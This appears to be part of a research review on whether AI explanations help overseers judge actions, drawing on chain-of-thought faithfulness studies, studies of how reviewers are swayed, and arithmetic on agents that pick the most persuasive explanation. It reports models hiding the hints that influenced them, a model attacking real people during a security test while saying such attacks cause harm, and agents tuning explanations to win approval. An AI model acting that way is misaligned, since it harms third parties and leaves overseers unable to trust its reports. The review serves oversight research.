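An explanation is useful only if it is hard for the AI to produce an equally convincing one for a bad action. How hard it must be depends on the stakes. Suppose a bad action does 100 times as much harm as blocking a good one, and the overseer has only the explanation to judge by. Approving the convincing cases is then worthwhile only if they include more than 100 good actions for each bad one. With 855 good actions among them, at most 8 of the 100 bad actions can have convincing explanations, compared with 50 in the first example.

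Developers can estimate how often an AI's explanations convince reviewers to approve bad actions by collecting actions they already know to be bad, having the AI argue for them, and counting how often reviewers are convinced. Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend the same kind of test in science, where researchers check how often a method produces a convincing result when there is nothing to find. The accuracy of the estimate depends on which bad actions the developers collect. If the AI's real mistakes are subtler than those, reviewers will catch fewer of them and the estimate will be too low.

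The explanation must also point out something the overseer would otherwise have missed or failed to use, and it must be able to change their decision. If the overseer already knows that the user asked for a cleanup, three more sentences about why tidy branches are good add little. It would help much more to learn that one branch contains changes from yesterday that are not in the main branch, because the overseer might then refuse.

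## Does the explanation give the real reason for the action, and does that matter?

An explanation can give an overseer useful facts about an action even if those facts played no part in the AI's choice. But when an agent writes that it selected some branches because the team had merged them, the overseer usually assumes that this was its actual reason. Long before language models existed, psychologists found that people's explanations of their own behavior often misstate its causes, even when nobody is trying to deceive anyone.

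### People explaining their own choices

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which researchers posing as consumer surveyors asked 52 passersby which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned position when giving a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position had made a difference, nearly everyone denied it.

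In another study, 81 students memorized pairs of words and then named the first example that came to mind in each of various categories. Eight of the pairs were meant to prompt particular answers. "Ocean" and "moon", for example, were meant to prompt the detergent Tide. These pairs doubled the average frequency of the intended answers, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could remember the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mothers used it, which may well have been true.

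Nisbett and Wilson argue that people asked for their reasons often don't consult any memory of how they decided. They work out what would plausibly cause such a choice, much as an outsider would. In an experiment that directly supports this, students read an upsetting passage from a novel, some in a version without a description of a baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moving they found the passage, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had added to the effect. Students who had read the shorter version predicted almost the same thing.

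If people explain their actions by citing whatever cause seems likely, their explanations will sound right to an overseer with similar ideas about causes, whether or not the explanations are faithful.

The evidence has limits. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, although they add that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than their subjects' reports. They also expect people to report accurately when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. Other psychologists have disputed the statistics in some of the studies and argued that people have some access to their own reasons. Most of the results also concern groups. About half of the students who gave an intended answer would have given it without the word pairs, so nobody can tell which individual explanations were mistaken.

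Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way around this last problem in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed people the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the one they had not chosen.

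People noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time, or at most 26% counting those who said afterwards that they had noticed something. In the remaining cases they explained a choice they had not made. Some of their reasons could not have been the real ones, as when a man who had chosen a blond woman explained his choice by citing the other woman's dark hair. Others seemed to be left over from the original choice, such as praise for the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph. Raters who did not know which photographs had been swapped found explanations of the swapped choices just as confident, detailed and emotional as those of real ones.

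People also miss swaps in what they eat and drink, which they might pay more attention to than a low-stakes choice between two strangers' faces. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, repeated the trick with jam and tea and found that people detected no more than a third of the swaps. Even when the experimenters replaced cinnamon-apple jam with bitter grapefruit, at most half noticed.

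Language models do better on the simplest version of this test, because the record of their choice is usually still in their context. In a pilot for *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), a model compared two responses, and the experimenter then congratulated it on preferring the one it had rejected. The model objected in 99 of 100 cases. In the other case, it called the rejected response "focused, clear, and relevant", though it had just criticized that response as unhelpful and repetitive.

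Models do worse when there is no record. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers told a model to choose secretly from ten numbered options. When they asked for its choice many times from the same point, the answers were spread across the ten, so it had not settled on one. Once it had named an option, its explanations supported that option. But when the researchers wrote a secret choice and a reason for it into the text the model was working from, the model later gave that reason. So a model can accurately report a reason that exists, and it can also supply one for a decision it had not made.

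### Planting a hint

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. It looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, and the usual way to test whether it is one is to plant a cause that the researchers know about:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer, say B.
2. Ask the question again with a hint that points to another answer, such as a remark that an expert favors C.
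3. If the model now answers C, conclude that the hint influenced it.
4. Read the chain of thought to see whether it acknowledges the hint.

If the hint changes 100 answers and the reasoning cites the hint in 40 of them, the model scores 40%. In the other 60, the reasoning typically gives reasons for the hinted answer based on the question itself, as though the model would have chosen it without the hint.

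Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces this kind of test to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that hints such as an expert's suggested answer swayed models whose reasoning never mentioned them. Those models had no special training in reasoning, but in 2025 Anthropic tested two models that had, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The unfaithful reasoning was longer on average than the faithful reasoning, so an overseer can't assume that a longer explanation is more faithful.

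Young tested 12 open-weight models with the same six kinds of hint on 498 questions. The scores ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and a model's family and training predicted its score better than its size did. A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in the reasoning about 87.5% of the time, but in the final answer only about 28.6% of the time. This difference matters because people often see only the answer. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that products may hide the chain of thought or show a summary written by a smaller model.

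These scores depend on how researchers decide what counts as acknowledging a hint. When Young applied three methods of deciding to the same 10,276 cases, the overall score varied by 12.9 percentage points, so small differences between models or between studies may mean little.

An agent also picks up information from emails, files and web pages while it works, and is unlikely to get its hints from a remark attached to a quiz question. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested 15 models in a setting closer to this. In one scenario, a county board had to vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model could learn whether the user was liberal or conservative. This information came either in the user's message or from a tool, as if the model had looked it up. It was either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as messages,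 from which the model had to infer them.

They then took the answers that matched the user's views and counted how often the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer. This is a stricter test than looking for any mention of the hint, since the reasoning can mention the user's politics without stating that the answer is being tailored to them. In all 15 models, the reasoning recorded the decision less often when the information came through a tool, and also less often when the model had to infer it. The gap for information that came through a tool ranged from 8 percentage points in one model to 77 in another. So a good score on the original hint test may be little evidence that an agent's reasoning will disclose tailoring based on what it has read in a user's files.

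### Contradictory answers, each with a reason

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested models without hints, which are artificial and leave open the objection that models give false reasons only when researchers set a trap. They asked ordinary factual questions in pairs, such as whether one place is south of another and, separately, whether the second is south of the first. Exactly one of the two answers should be yes.

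For example, when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no, correctly, because India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina is in the southern. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it often answered no again, arguing that the two places are on different continents, so "south of" has no practical meaning. Over 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second.

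Either argument might satisfy someone who saw only that one. Together they suggest that the model leaned toward "no" and produced the arguments afterwards. In other pairs, a model gave different release dates for the same film, depending on which date supported its answer.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested 15 leading models on 4,834 pairs of questions. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model contradicted itself often and the contradiction fitted a general lean toward yes or no on questions of that type. The rates ran from 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning to 13% for GPT-4o-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only a quarter of the hints in Anthropic's test, but that test measures something different, since a model can be consistent on plain factual questions and still fail to mention an influence that someone has planted.

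The researchers don't claim to have proved that the answer came first. The wording of a question might change which facts a model recalls, and those facts might be the real reason for its answer. But the researchers found signs of the lean toward yes or no inside the models before any reasoning began. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes a similar result from Mirtaheri and Belkin about hints. Measurements taken inside a model before it wrote any reasoning predicted whether it would use a hint, and they were as accurate as a second AI's judgment from reading the entire chain of thought.

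### Incomplete or false?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that the hint test confuses incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones. A model produces its answer through a vast number of small calculations, and no readable paragraph could list them all. Reasoning that omits the hint may still describe other things that contributed to the answer. In some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. When models had more room to reason, they mentioned the hint more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings.

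Another way to test faithfulness is to interfere with the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) cuts a chain of thought short after each sentence and makes the model answer at once. If the model already gives its final answer after two sentences out of ten, the other eight probably did not help produce that answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts an error into the reasoning and checks whether the rest of the text follows it. Neither test settles the matter alone, because reasoning that comes after a decision can still describe it accurately, as when a chess player explains a move they have already made.

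Work reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) suggests that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task, and that models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. If so, an overseer should be most careful with explanations of easy actions. An agent may have to reason in writing to repair a difficult bug, but it can choose branches with "old" in their names without writing anything, so the message in which it then asks for approval plays no part in the choice.

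Zaman and Srivastava are right that an explanation's omission of a hint does not prove that its stated reasons are false. For an overseer, though, an incomplete explanation can be as bad as a false one. If an agent gives three real reasons for a deletion but doesn't mention that an instruction in a stranger's email also contributed to its choice, it has left out what the overseer most needed to know.

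### What a model says when asked and what it does

The simple remedy of asking the AI separately what it thinks of the action may not work, because the answer can be a poor guide to behavior. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published evidence of this in October 2026. During one of AISI's cybersecurity tests in July, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack people who had nothing to do with the test. AISI (2026) says this caused no real-world harm.

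Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in a simulation and gradually added evidence that the target was a real person outside the test. From the same point, they either let the model carry on with its task or asked it about the attack. As the evidence grew, the model more often answered that attacking would harm a real person, but it attacked just as often. Six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would cause harm. The result depends partly on the wording, since a plainer question about whether the person was real produced a clear gap between answers and actions in only three models.

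The reasoning that accompanied the attacks was also poor. Mythos 5 often wrote that its target was only simulated. In one case it inferred this from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which it took as a sign that the project's owner was an AI. A human programmer who used such an assistant would have the same file, so the file is no evidence either way. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that the person was simulated, and saw none that the person was real.

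Careless reasoning should produce some errors that favor stopping and some that favor carrying on. When all the errors favor carrying on, this suggests that the conclusion was shaping the arguments. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and think the evidence supports it, though they could not determine what in the model's training had caused it. If an overseer had asked Mythos 5 whether such an attack was acceptable, and it had answered that the attack would hurt someone, the overseer would have had good reason to expect the model to stop.

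### When a sound reason is enough

An overseer doesn't always have to find out the real reason for an action. If a mathematician guesses a theorem in a dream and constructs a valid proof the next morning, the theorem is true regardless of where the guess came from. A computer can check some proofs without anyone having to trust their source.

An action can likewise be right even if the explanation doesn't give the real reason for it. Suppose again that the agent chose the branches by their names and added its three reasons afterwards. The overseer confirms all three, asks whether the company has any other reason to keep the branches, and learns that it doesn't. The deletion is then a good one, and refusing it because the agent thought of the reasons too late would keep the branches for no benefit. Similarly, the corrupt Chancellor's tax on sugary drinks still reduces obesity.

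This argument applies only to reasons the overseer has checked. A valid proof persuades a reader who can follow it, but most overseers take at least some of an agent's claims on trust, and then it matters how the agent came to make them. If the agent looked at the branches before deciding, it was reporting what it found when it said they were merged, but if it added that statement to complete a request, it may not have looked at all.

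In some cases, courts have refused to uphold an official's decision based on good reasons that the official gave only afterwards. An overseer has further grounds for caution even when every reason the AI gives is true.

### When the real reason matters

The most practical of these grounds is that people rarely approve just one action. An overseer who checks 20 deletions and finds that every branch was merged may tell the agent to go ahead without asking next time. This would be reasonable if the agent selects merged branches. If it instead selects names containing "old" or "tmp", it has behaved identically so far, but next month it will delete a colleague's unfinished work in a branch called "tmp-payments". In that case, the agent's stated reason justified the 20 deletions but didn't describe the rule it will follow for the next one.

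Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, describes a similar problem with models that explain human decisions. A system that predicts what people choose and then adds a persuasive story will pass any test that rewards accurate predictions and good stories. Wang recommends looking for evidence that would be different if the story were only a rationalization. An overseer could test the agent this way by giving it a merged branch with an ordinary name and an unmerged one called "old", and seeing which it proposes to delete.

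The real reason also affects what an overseer can conclude when an explanation mentions no objection. Suppose there is a serious objection to 10% of an agent's proposals. One agent weighs the objections before it decides, and its faithful explanations mention 80% of the serious ones. Another decides first, then collects points in favor, and mentions only 10%. Neither reports a serious objection that doesn't exist. Both agents could give the same true reasons for a proposal and mention no objection. The chance that there is a serious one would then fall from 10% to 2.2% with the first agent, but only to 9.1% with the second.

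A post-hoc rationalization can mislead even if every statement in it is true. Almost any action has something in its favor, so an agent that looks only for support will usually find some. Asking it for more reasons won't help much, because it will again look only for support.

Sometimes the overseer's approval also depends on the motive. A hospital might let an AI assistant open a patient's record to help with treatment but not to collect material for an advertisement. If the assistant opens the record for advertising and cites a real need for treatment, its justification may be sound, but the overseer has approved a different use of the record from the one the assistant is making. The motive also matters when an overseer is deciding how much to trust an AI in future. An official who learned why the Chancellor had introduced her tax might keep the tax and still want her removed from office.

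It is debatable whether an AI has motives in the sense that a Chancellor does, but an overseer can ask what would have changed the AI's behavior without settling that question. If the assistant would have opened the record even if the patient had needed no treatment, then treatment was not the reason.

### Faithful explanations of bad actions

Reviewers can also give faithfulness too much credit. On a set of medical questions in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), Claude 4.1 Opus was right 89% of the time without a hint and 20% of the time with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. The accuracy of two other leading models fell about as much. If a model like this had acknowledged the hint every time, it would have scored perfectly on faithfulness and still given the wrong answer four times out of five.

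Candor about the real reason helps if the overseer can see that the reason is bad. If an AI says, "I chose this drug because a note in the file recommended it," the doctor knows to check the note. But a doctor who trusts whoever wrote the note may find the explanation reassuring and approve the same mistake. Reasoning that shows concern about consequences doesn't guarantee a safe action either. In AISI's simulations, models had explicitly considered real-world harm in 11% to 57% of their attacks, depending on the model.

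Lack and colleagues would go further and discourage people from asking models for their reasons at all. They argue that step-by-step reasoning looks like human thought, which makes people more likely to treat a model as an authority and defer to it. They accept that the reasoning may still make answers more accurate. Their warning is fair for a reader who can't check an explanation, but an overseer who can investigate would lose useful leads by following their advice. For example, if an agent writes that it is deleting a branch because it created that branch, the overseer knows to check who created it.

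## Do explanations help reviewers reject wrong answers?

In most experiments, explanations make reviewers more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it is right or wrong, and do little or nothing to help them tell the difference. The clearest exceptions are tasks in which the explanation makes a mistake easy to see. None of the experiments used an AI trained to persuade reviewers.

### One answer, with and without a justification

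Cai and colleagues built a benchmark called JUPE that varies only the explanation. An AI judge sees an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and rates the answer on a four-step scale from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct." The two lower ratings count as rejections. In other runs, the judge rates the same answer with an explanation attached.

The main set has 180 questions about medical images, charts, and pictures that often lead models to describe things that aren't there. GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, answered 84 correctly and 96 incorrectly. It also wrote an 80 to 100 word justification for each answer, under instructions not to invent visual details. In one, it wrote that Pakistan's line ends lowest on a chart and Ethiopia's just above it, so Ethiopia finished with the second-lowest GDP per person.

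On average, the 14 judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers without an explanation and 29.7% with a plain justification, a fall of 12.7 percentage points. They also rejected fewer right answers:

| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | 0.54 | −0.46 |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% | 0.61 | −0.84 |
| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% | 0.63 | −0.88 |
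| Deliberate persuasion | 29.9% | 12.6% | 0.62 | −0.84 |
| Empty | 45.5% | 25.1% | 0.56 | −0.39 |
| Mismatched | 74.5% | 54.0% | 0.56 | 0.38 |

The last two columns are calculated from the average rates. With a plain justification, the judges became much more willing to accept answers (c fell from −0.46 to −0.84) but only slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones (d′ rose from 0.54 to 0.61).

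Cai and colleagues calculated both measures for each judge separately and then averaged the changes. Plain justifications lowered c by 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.50). They raised d′ by 0.04, but the 95% confidence interval was −0.16 to 0.26, so they may have somewhat improved or worsened the judges' discrimination.

Most of this effect did not show in overall accuracy, which fell by less than two points because the average judge accepted about 12 more of the 96 wrong answers but also 9 more of the 84 right ones. The explanations swayed even confident judges, who accepted more than a third of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect" when they saw the same answers with a plausible explanation.

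Deliberate persuasion worked no better than plain justification. GPT-5.4 mini rewrote its reasoning using 41 persuasion techniques, including compliments, appeals to authority and threats. Three AI models, including GPT-5.4 mini, scored how much persuasive rhetoric each technique produced, and the scores were unrelated to how far the judges' rejection rate fell. Threats cut rejection of wrong answers by 15.2 points, and packing in information cut it by 14.4. An overseer therefore can't screen out misleading explanations by looking for a manipulative tone.

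Persuasive explanations can mislead even judges who know the answer. Cai and colleagues took easy questions, which the judges could answer correctly 93% of the time, and had GPT-5.4 mini argue for deliberately wrong answers. The judges rejected 84% of the wrong answers without an explanation and 77% with a persuasive one.

### Empty and mismatched explanations

Cai and colleagues found that attaching an empty explanation to an answer made judges slightly stricter. They were testing whether any text beside an answer makes it look more credible, so they used a paragraph about "key visual elements" and "relevant factors" that would fit any image.

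The researchers also attached explanations that belonged to other questions, such as reasoning about disease in Tajikistan for a question about GDP. Judges then rejected three-quarters of the wrong answers but also more than half of the right ones. So judges do read explanations and notice when one doesn't support the answer, but they are much worse at noticing when the image doesn't support the explanation.

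Explanations did not make two judges more inclined to accept answers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% of wrong answers without an explanation and 67.7% with a plain one, but it rejected 69.8% with the empty text, so the explanation's content did not help. With an explanation, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers (38.5%, up from 28.1%) and fewer right ones, which raised its d′ by 0.50. However, the empty text alone raised its d′ by 0.29, and on separate questions about everyday scenes, plain justifications made it reject fewer wrong answers.

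### Telling the judge to be careful

Cai and colleagues gave ten judges persuasive explanations and tested whether adding a sentence of advice to the judges' instructions helped them reject wrong answers. Without advice, the judges rejected 40.2% of wrong answers when they saw no explanation and 24.4% when they saw one. Warning them that the explanation might bias them, or that it might be persuasive, raised the lower rate to only about 25%, and asking them to summarize the explanation first did not help. Asking them to work out their own answer first raised the rate to 27.5%, and asking them to be conservative about accepting answers raised it to 30.4%.

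Even the best result came partly from general strictness, since judges told to be conservative also rejected more right answers. Google's Gemma 3-12B, which responded most to the instruction, went from rejecting 25.8% of wrong answers to 48.5%, but its rejections of right answers rose from 9.8% to 24.8%. Its d′, which measures how well it tells right answers from wrong ones, stayed at 0.64. The added strictness can still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one.

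The commercial judges ran with their built-in reasoning at its lowest setting, and stronger judges with more time to think might be less swayed by explanations. However, when six open-weight judges had to reason in writing before giving a verdict, plain justifications still raised their average rating of wrong answers by 11.5 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 14.1 when they answered directly.

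### People reviewing an AI's answers

Researchers call it over-reliance when a person accepts an AI's wrong output. *Show me the evidence* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who adopts a mistaken diagnosis without comparing it with the patient's symptoms. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI was usually far more accurate than the people in the many early studies that seemed to show explanations improving people's decisions. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, people helped by the AI 75%, and the AI alone 87%, so anything that made people defer to the AI more would have raised their score.

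Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which the AI was about as good as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers and, after screening, had around 100 in each condition. Some judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right 84% of the time. Others answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI that was right 65% of the time. The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation.

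Explanations did not clearly improve accuracy on any task. On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when the AI also highlighted the words behind its answer. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects again offset each other in the average.

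The logic questions come closest to an agent arguing for an action. One of the researchers wrote a short argument for every option, matching the tone of the test-preparation book's explanation of the correct one. People saw similar arguments for right and wrong answers, so the arguments were weak evidence of which was right.

Book reviews were an exception, with explanations raising people's accuracy by 5 points when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot those mistakes unaided, and that participants may have come to trust the AI less because they learned after each review whether they had been right. People approving an agent's actions rarely get feedback that quickly.

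### Convincing but wrong

The cost of a wrong explanation is easiest to see in fact-checking. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 online workers to judge 20 claims each, half of them true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia with the aim of fooling readers. One group of 16 had no help, another read ten Wikipedia passages found by a search system, and another read ChatGPT's verdict with a paragraph explaining it. (The remaining two groups saw other combinations.)

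| Help given | All claims | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 61% | 49% | |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| ChatGPT explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |

People who read ChatGPT's explanations were as accurate as people who read the passages, and took less than half the time. But when ChatGPT was wrong, they did worse than people who had no help. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. When asked how they had decided, they often said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the subject.

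ChatGPT's verdicts were right 78% of the time, so people who read its explanations would have done slightly better by always agreeing with it. We can't tell from the experiment how much harm the explanations did beyond any harm from the verdict alone, because the people who saw no explanations saw no verdict either. Showing people arguments for both sides reduced over-reliance but didn't make them more accurate than showing them the passages did.

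In more recent studies, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answers, but results differ on how much of the increase involved wrong answers. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed the AI more often when it explained itself, largely when it was wrong, and their overall accuracy did not change. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised people's acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice they overrode fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, which could be due to chance.

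That second result is more encouraging, since accepting more good advice without becoming less likely to override wrong advice would be an improvement. But its margin of error is wide. The odds of overriding wrong advice may have fallen by as much as 31% or risen by as much as 20%.

When an AI explains its advice, people are somewhat able to tell whether the advice is right. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice and then saw the AI's recommendation. They switched to the AI's answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong. Longer explanations may not help people judge better. In an experiment described in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), longer explanations made people more confident in the AI's answers but no better at telling the right ones from the wrong ones.

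### When a mistake is easy to see

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that over-reliance is partly a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many will skip the check and accept the answer.

In five studies with a total of 731 participants, researchers used mazes to test whether explanations help people reject an AI's wrong answers. A simulated AI suggested which of four exits was the real one and was right 80% of the time. For some participants, it also highlighted its route. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

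Highlighting the route made no clear difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes. It reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares by 50. The theory predicts this, because such a maze is hard to solve but a colored line is fairly easy to trace. Written directions ("left, up, right") gave the same route but took more effort to follow, and people who read them accepted wrong exits about as often as people who had no explanation.

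An even more obvious version turned the route blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. People also relied less on wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

The researchers designed these explanations so that every wrong answer came with a visible fault, an advantage that an agent's explanations may lack. If the AI had instead written a smooth paragraph about how it searched the maze, the explanation would not have shown a wall blocking its route.

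### Fok and Weld's account

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes that the results are mixed because an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the reader verify the answer. The paper's standard for success is complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either would alone.

They compare a good explanation to the certificate for a hard computing problem. Finding a route through a large maze may take a long search, but checking a proposed route only requires following it. The person can then accept the answers that pass and put effort into the ones that fail. The check may be one-sided, because a proposed route that goes through a wall doesn't prove that no other route exists.

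On this account, it hardly matters whether an explanation faithfully describes how the AI reached its answer. A valid route through a maze proves that the maze has a way out, however the AI found it. A list of the words that most influenced an AI's judgment of a review may be accurate and still leave the reader unable to tell whether the review is fake.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanations let people verify the AI's answer. All five results with verifiable explanations showed complementary performance, meaning that people and the AI did better together than either did alone. Of the other 24, 21 did not, and in the remaining three, people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answers and confidence. But Fok and Weld classified the results after they were published, and they accept that verifiability is a matter of degree. For example, they count the arguments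 in Bansal and colleagues' logic questions as unverifiable, although a patient reader could test some of them.

The account fits the maze results well. It also helps explain why Si and colleagues' participants did better with Wikipedia passages than with ChatGPT's explanations when ChatGPT was wrong. The passages gave them something to check a claim against.

JUPE is harder to fit into this pattern because its judges had the image and could have compared each explanation with it. In the set of everyday scenes, Cai and colleagues also drew a red box around the object that the proposed answer named. Twelve judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers without an explanation, 57.5% with a plain explanation and 50.3% with an explanation plus the box. The box made the object easier to find even though it was the wrong object, so pointing to something real can make a wrong answer more convincing.

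Fok and Weld could reply that their theory is about people, and that checking a JUPE explanation takes about as much work as answering the question. Their theory seems right that an explanation needs to be checkable, but someone also has to check it, and people skip easy checks too. Lack and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see one of Google's AI summaries click through to verify it against its source.

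Complementary performance is also a questionable goal for an overseer. Suppose an agent is right 99% of the time and its mistakes are disastrous. A reviewer who caught half of those mistakes but wrongly blocked 2% of the good actions would be less accurate than the agent alone, but still well worth having. An explanation that helped the reviewer catch more of the mistakes would be useful even though it failed Fok and Weld's test.

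### From answers to actions

For a rough idea of how a similar shift could affect an overseer, suppose the average JUPE judge reviewed 1,000 actions, 100 of them bad, and rejected the same shares as in the benchmark. With plain justifications, it would block 96 fewer good actions but approve 13 more bad ones, on top of the 58 it would have approved anyway. The justifications would do net harm if approving a bad action were more than about 7.6 times as harmful as blocking a good one.

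Those shares may be different when people approve an AI's actions. More than half of the answers in JUPE were wrong, and a reviewer who sees only one mistake in a hundred proposals may become less watchful. But someone risking a company's data has more reason to check than a worker earning a few cents per answer, and the maze study suggests that this matters. An overseer may also know the system well, and can often ask a question, run a test or postpone the decision, which few of the participants could do.

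The evidence available to the reviewer differs too. JUPE's judges had the image, and Bansal and colleagues' participants had the whole review, but a person asked to approve deleting some branches may see only a command and three reasons. An experiment that shows reviewers all the evidence from the start can't measure how much that person would learn from a true explanation.

I expect the direction of the effect to carry over better than its size. A reviewer who accepts more quiz answers because they come with reasons will probably accept more actions that come with reasons too. But a careful reviewer can find the error in a quiz answer by checking it against the image or the source. A deletion can be wrong because it breaks a promise to an auditor that nobody mentioned, and these experiments barely test whether reviewers notice what an explanation leaves out.

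## What happens when explanations are optimized to win approval?

Optimizing explanations to win approval usually makes them weaker evidence that an action is good. Good actions tend to have convincing explanations already, so optimization mostly improves the explanations of bad ones. This can happen without training if an agent writes several explanations and submits the one most likely to win approval.

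### The best of four

In the earlier example of 1,000 actions, the agent gave convincing explanations for 95% of the 900 good actions and 50% of the 100 bad ones. Suppose it now writes four explanations for each action and submits the one most likely to convince the reviewer. A bad action is rejected only if none of the four is convincing, which has a probability of 0.5⁴, or about 6%. So about 94% of bad actions now have a convincing explanation, as do nearly 100% of good ones.

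The overseer then receives about 994 convincing explanations, 94 of them for bad actions. A convincingly explained action now has a 9.4% chance of being bad, barely below the 10% chance before the overseer read anything. When the agent wrote only one explanation, the chance was 5.5%.

Explanations that are harder to fake lose their value more slowly. The table gives the share of convincingly explained actions that are bad:

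| Explanations written per action | One attempt convinces for 50% of bad actions | One attempt convinces for 5% of bad actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 9.4% | 2.0% |
| 20 | 10.0% | 6.7% |

These figures assume that the attempts are independent, so that each explanation of a bad action has the same chance of convincing the reviewer. That is roughly true if the reviewer can't tell good actions from bad and reacts only to the wording, but not if they know something that would make them reject an action however it was explained. Suppose the reviewer would reject a third of the bad actions for such a reason, perhaps because they recognize a colleague's branch in the list, and that each explanation of the others has a 75% chance of convincing them. One explanation still convinces the reviewer for half of the bad actions, but the best of four does so for only 66%, and 6.9% of the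 convincing cases are bad instead of 9.4%.

The result also depends on the reviewer seeing only the winning explanation. If the attempts are independent, an overseer who read all four explanations and approved only when every one was convincing would approve 733 good actions and about 6 bad ones, so fewer than 1% of the approved actions would be bad. An agent also benefits from selection when it rewords its request after each refusal until someone approves it, unless the overseer counts the earlier refusals against it.

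### Choosing the most persuasive reply

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested this kind of selection on people. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with a language model and rated their agreement with a statement about that issue. In some conditions, a second model, trained to predict persuasiveness, chose each reply from at least 12 candidates.

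With two open-weight models, selection moved opinions 2.3 points further on a 100-point scale, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points. With commercial models, selection moved opinions only about 0.6 points further. The researchers suggest that those models' candidate replies were too similar to give the selector much choice. If so, the attempts were far from independent.

Other ways of increasing persuasion reduced accuracy more. Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence was the most persuasive of eight strategies. When one version of GPT-4o was given that instruction, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than an older one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

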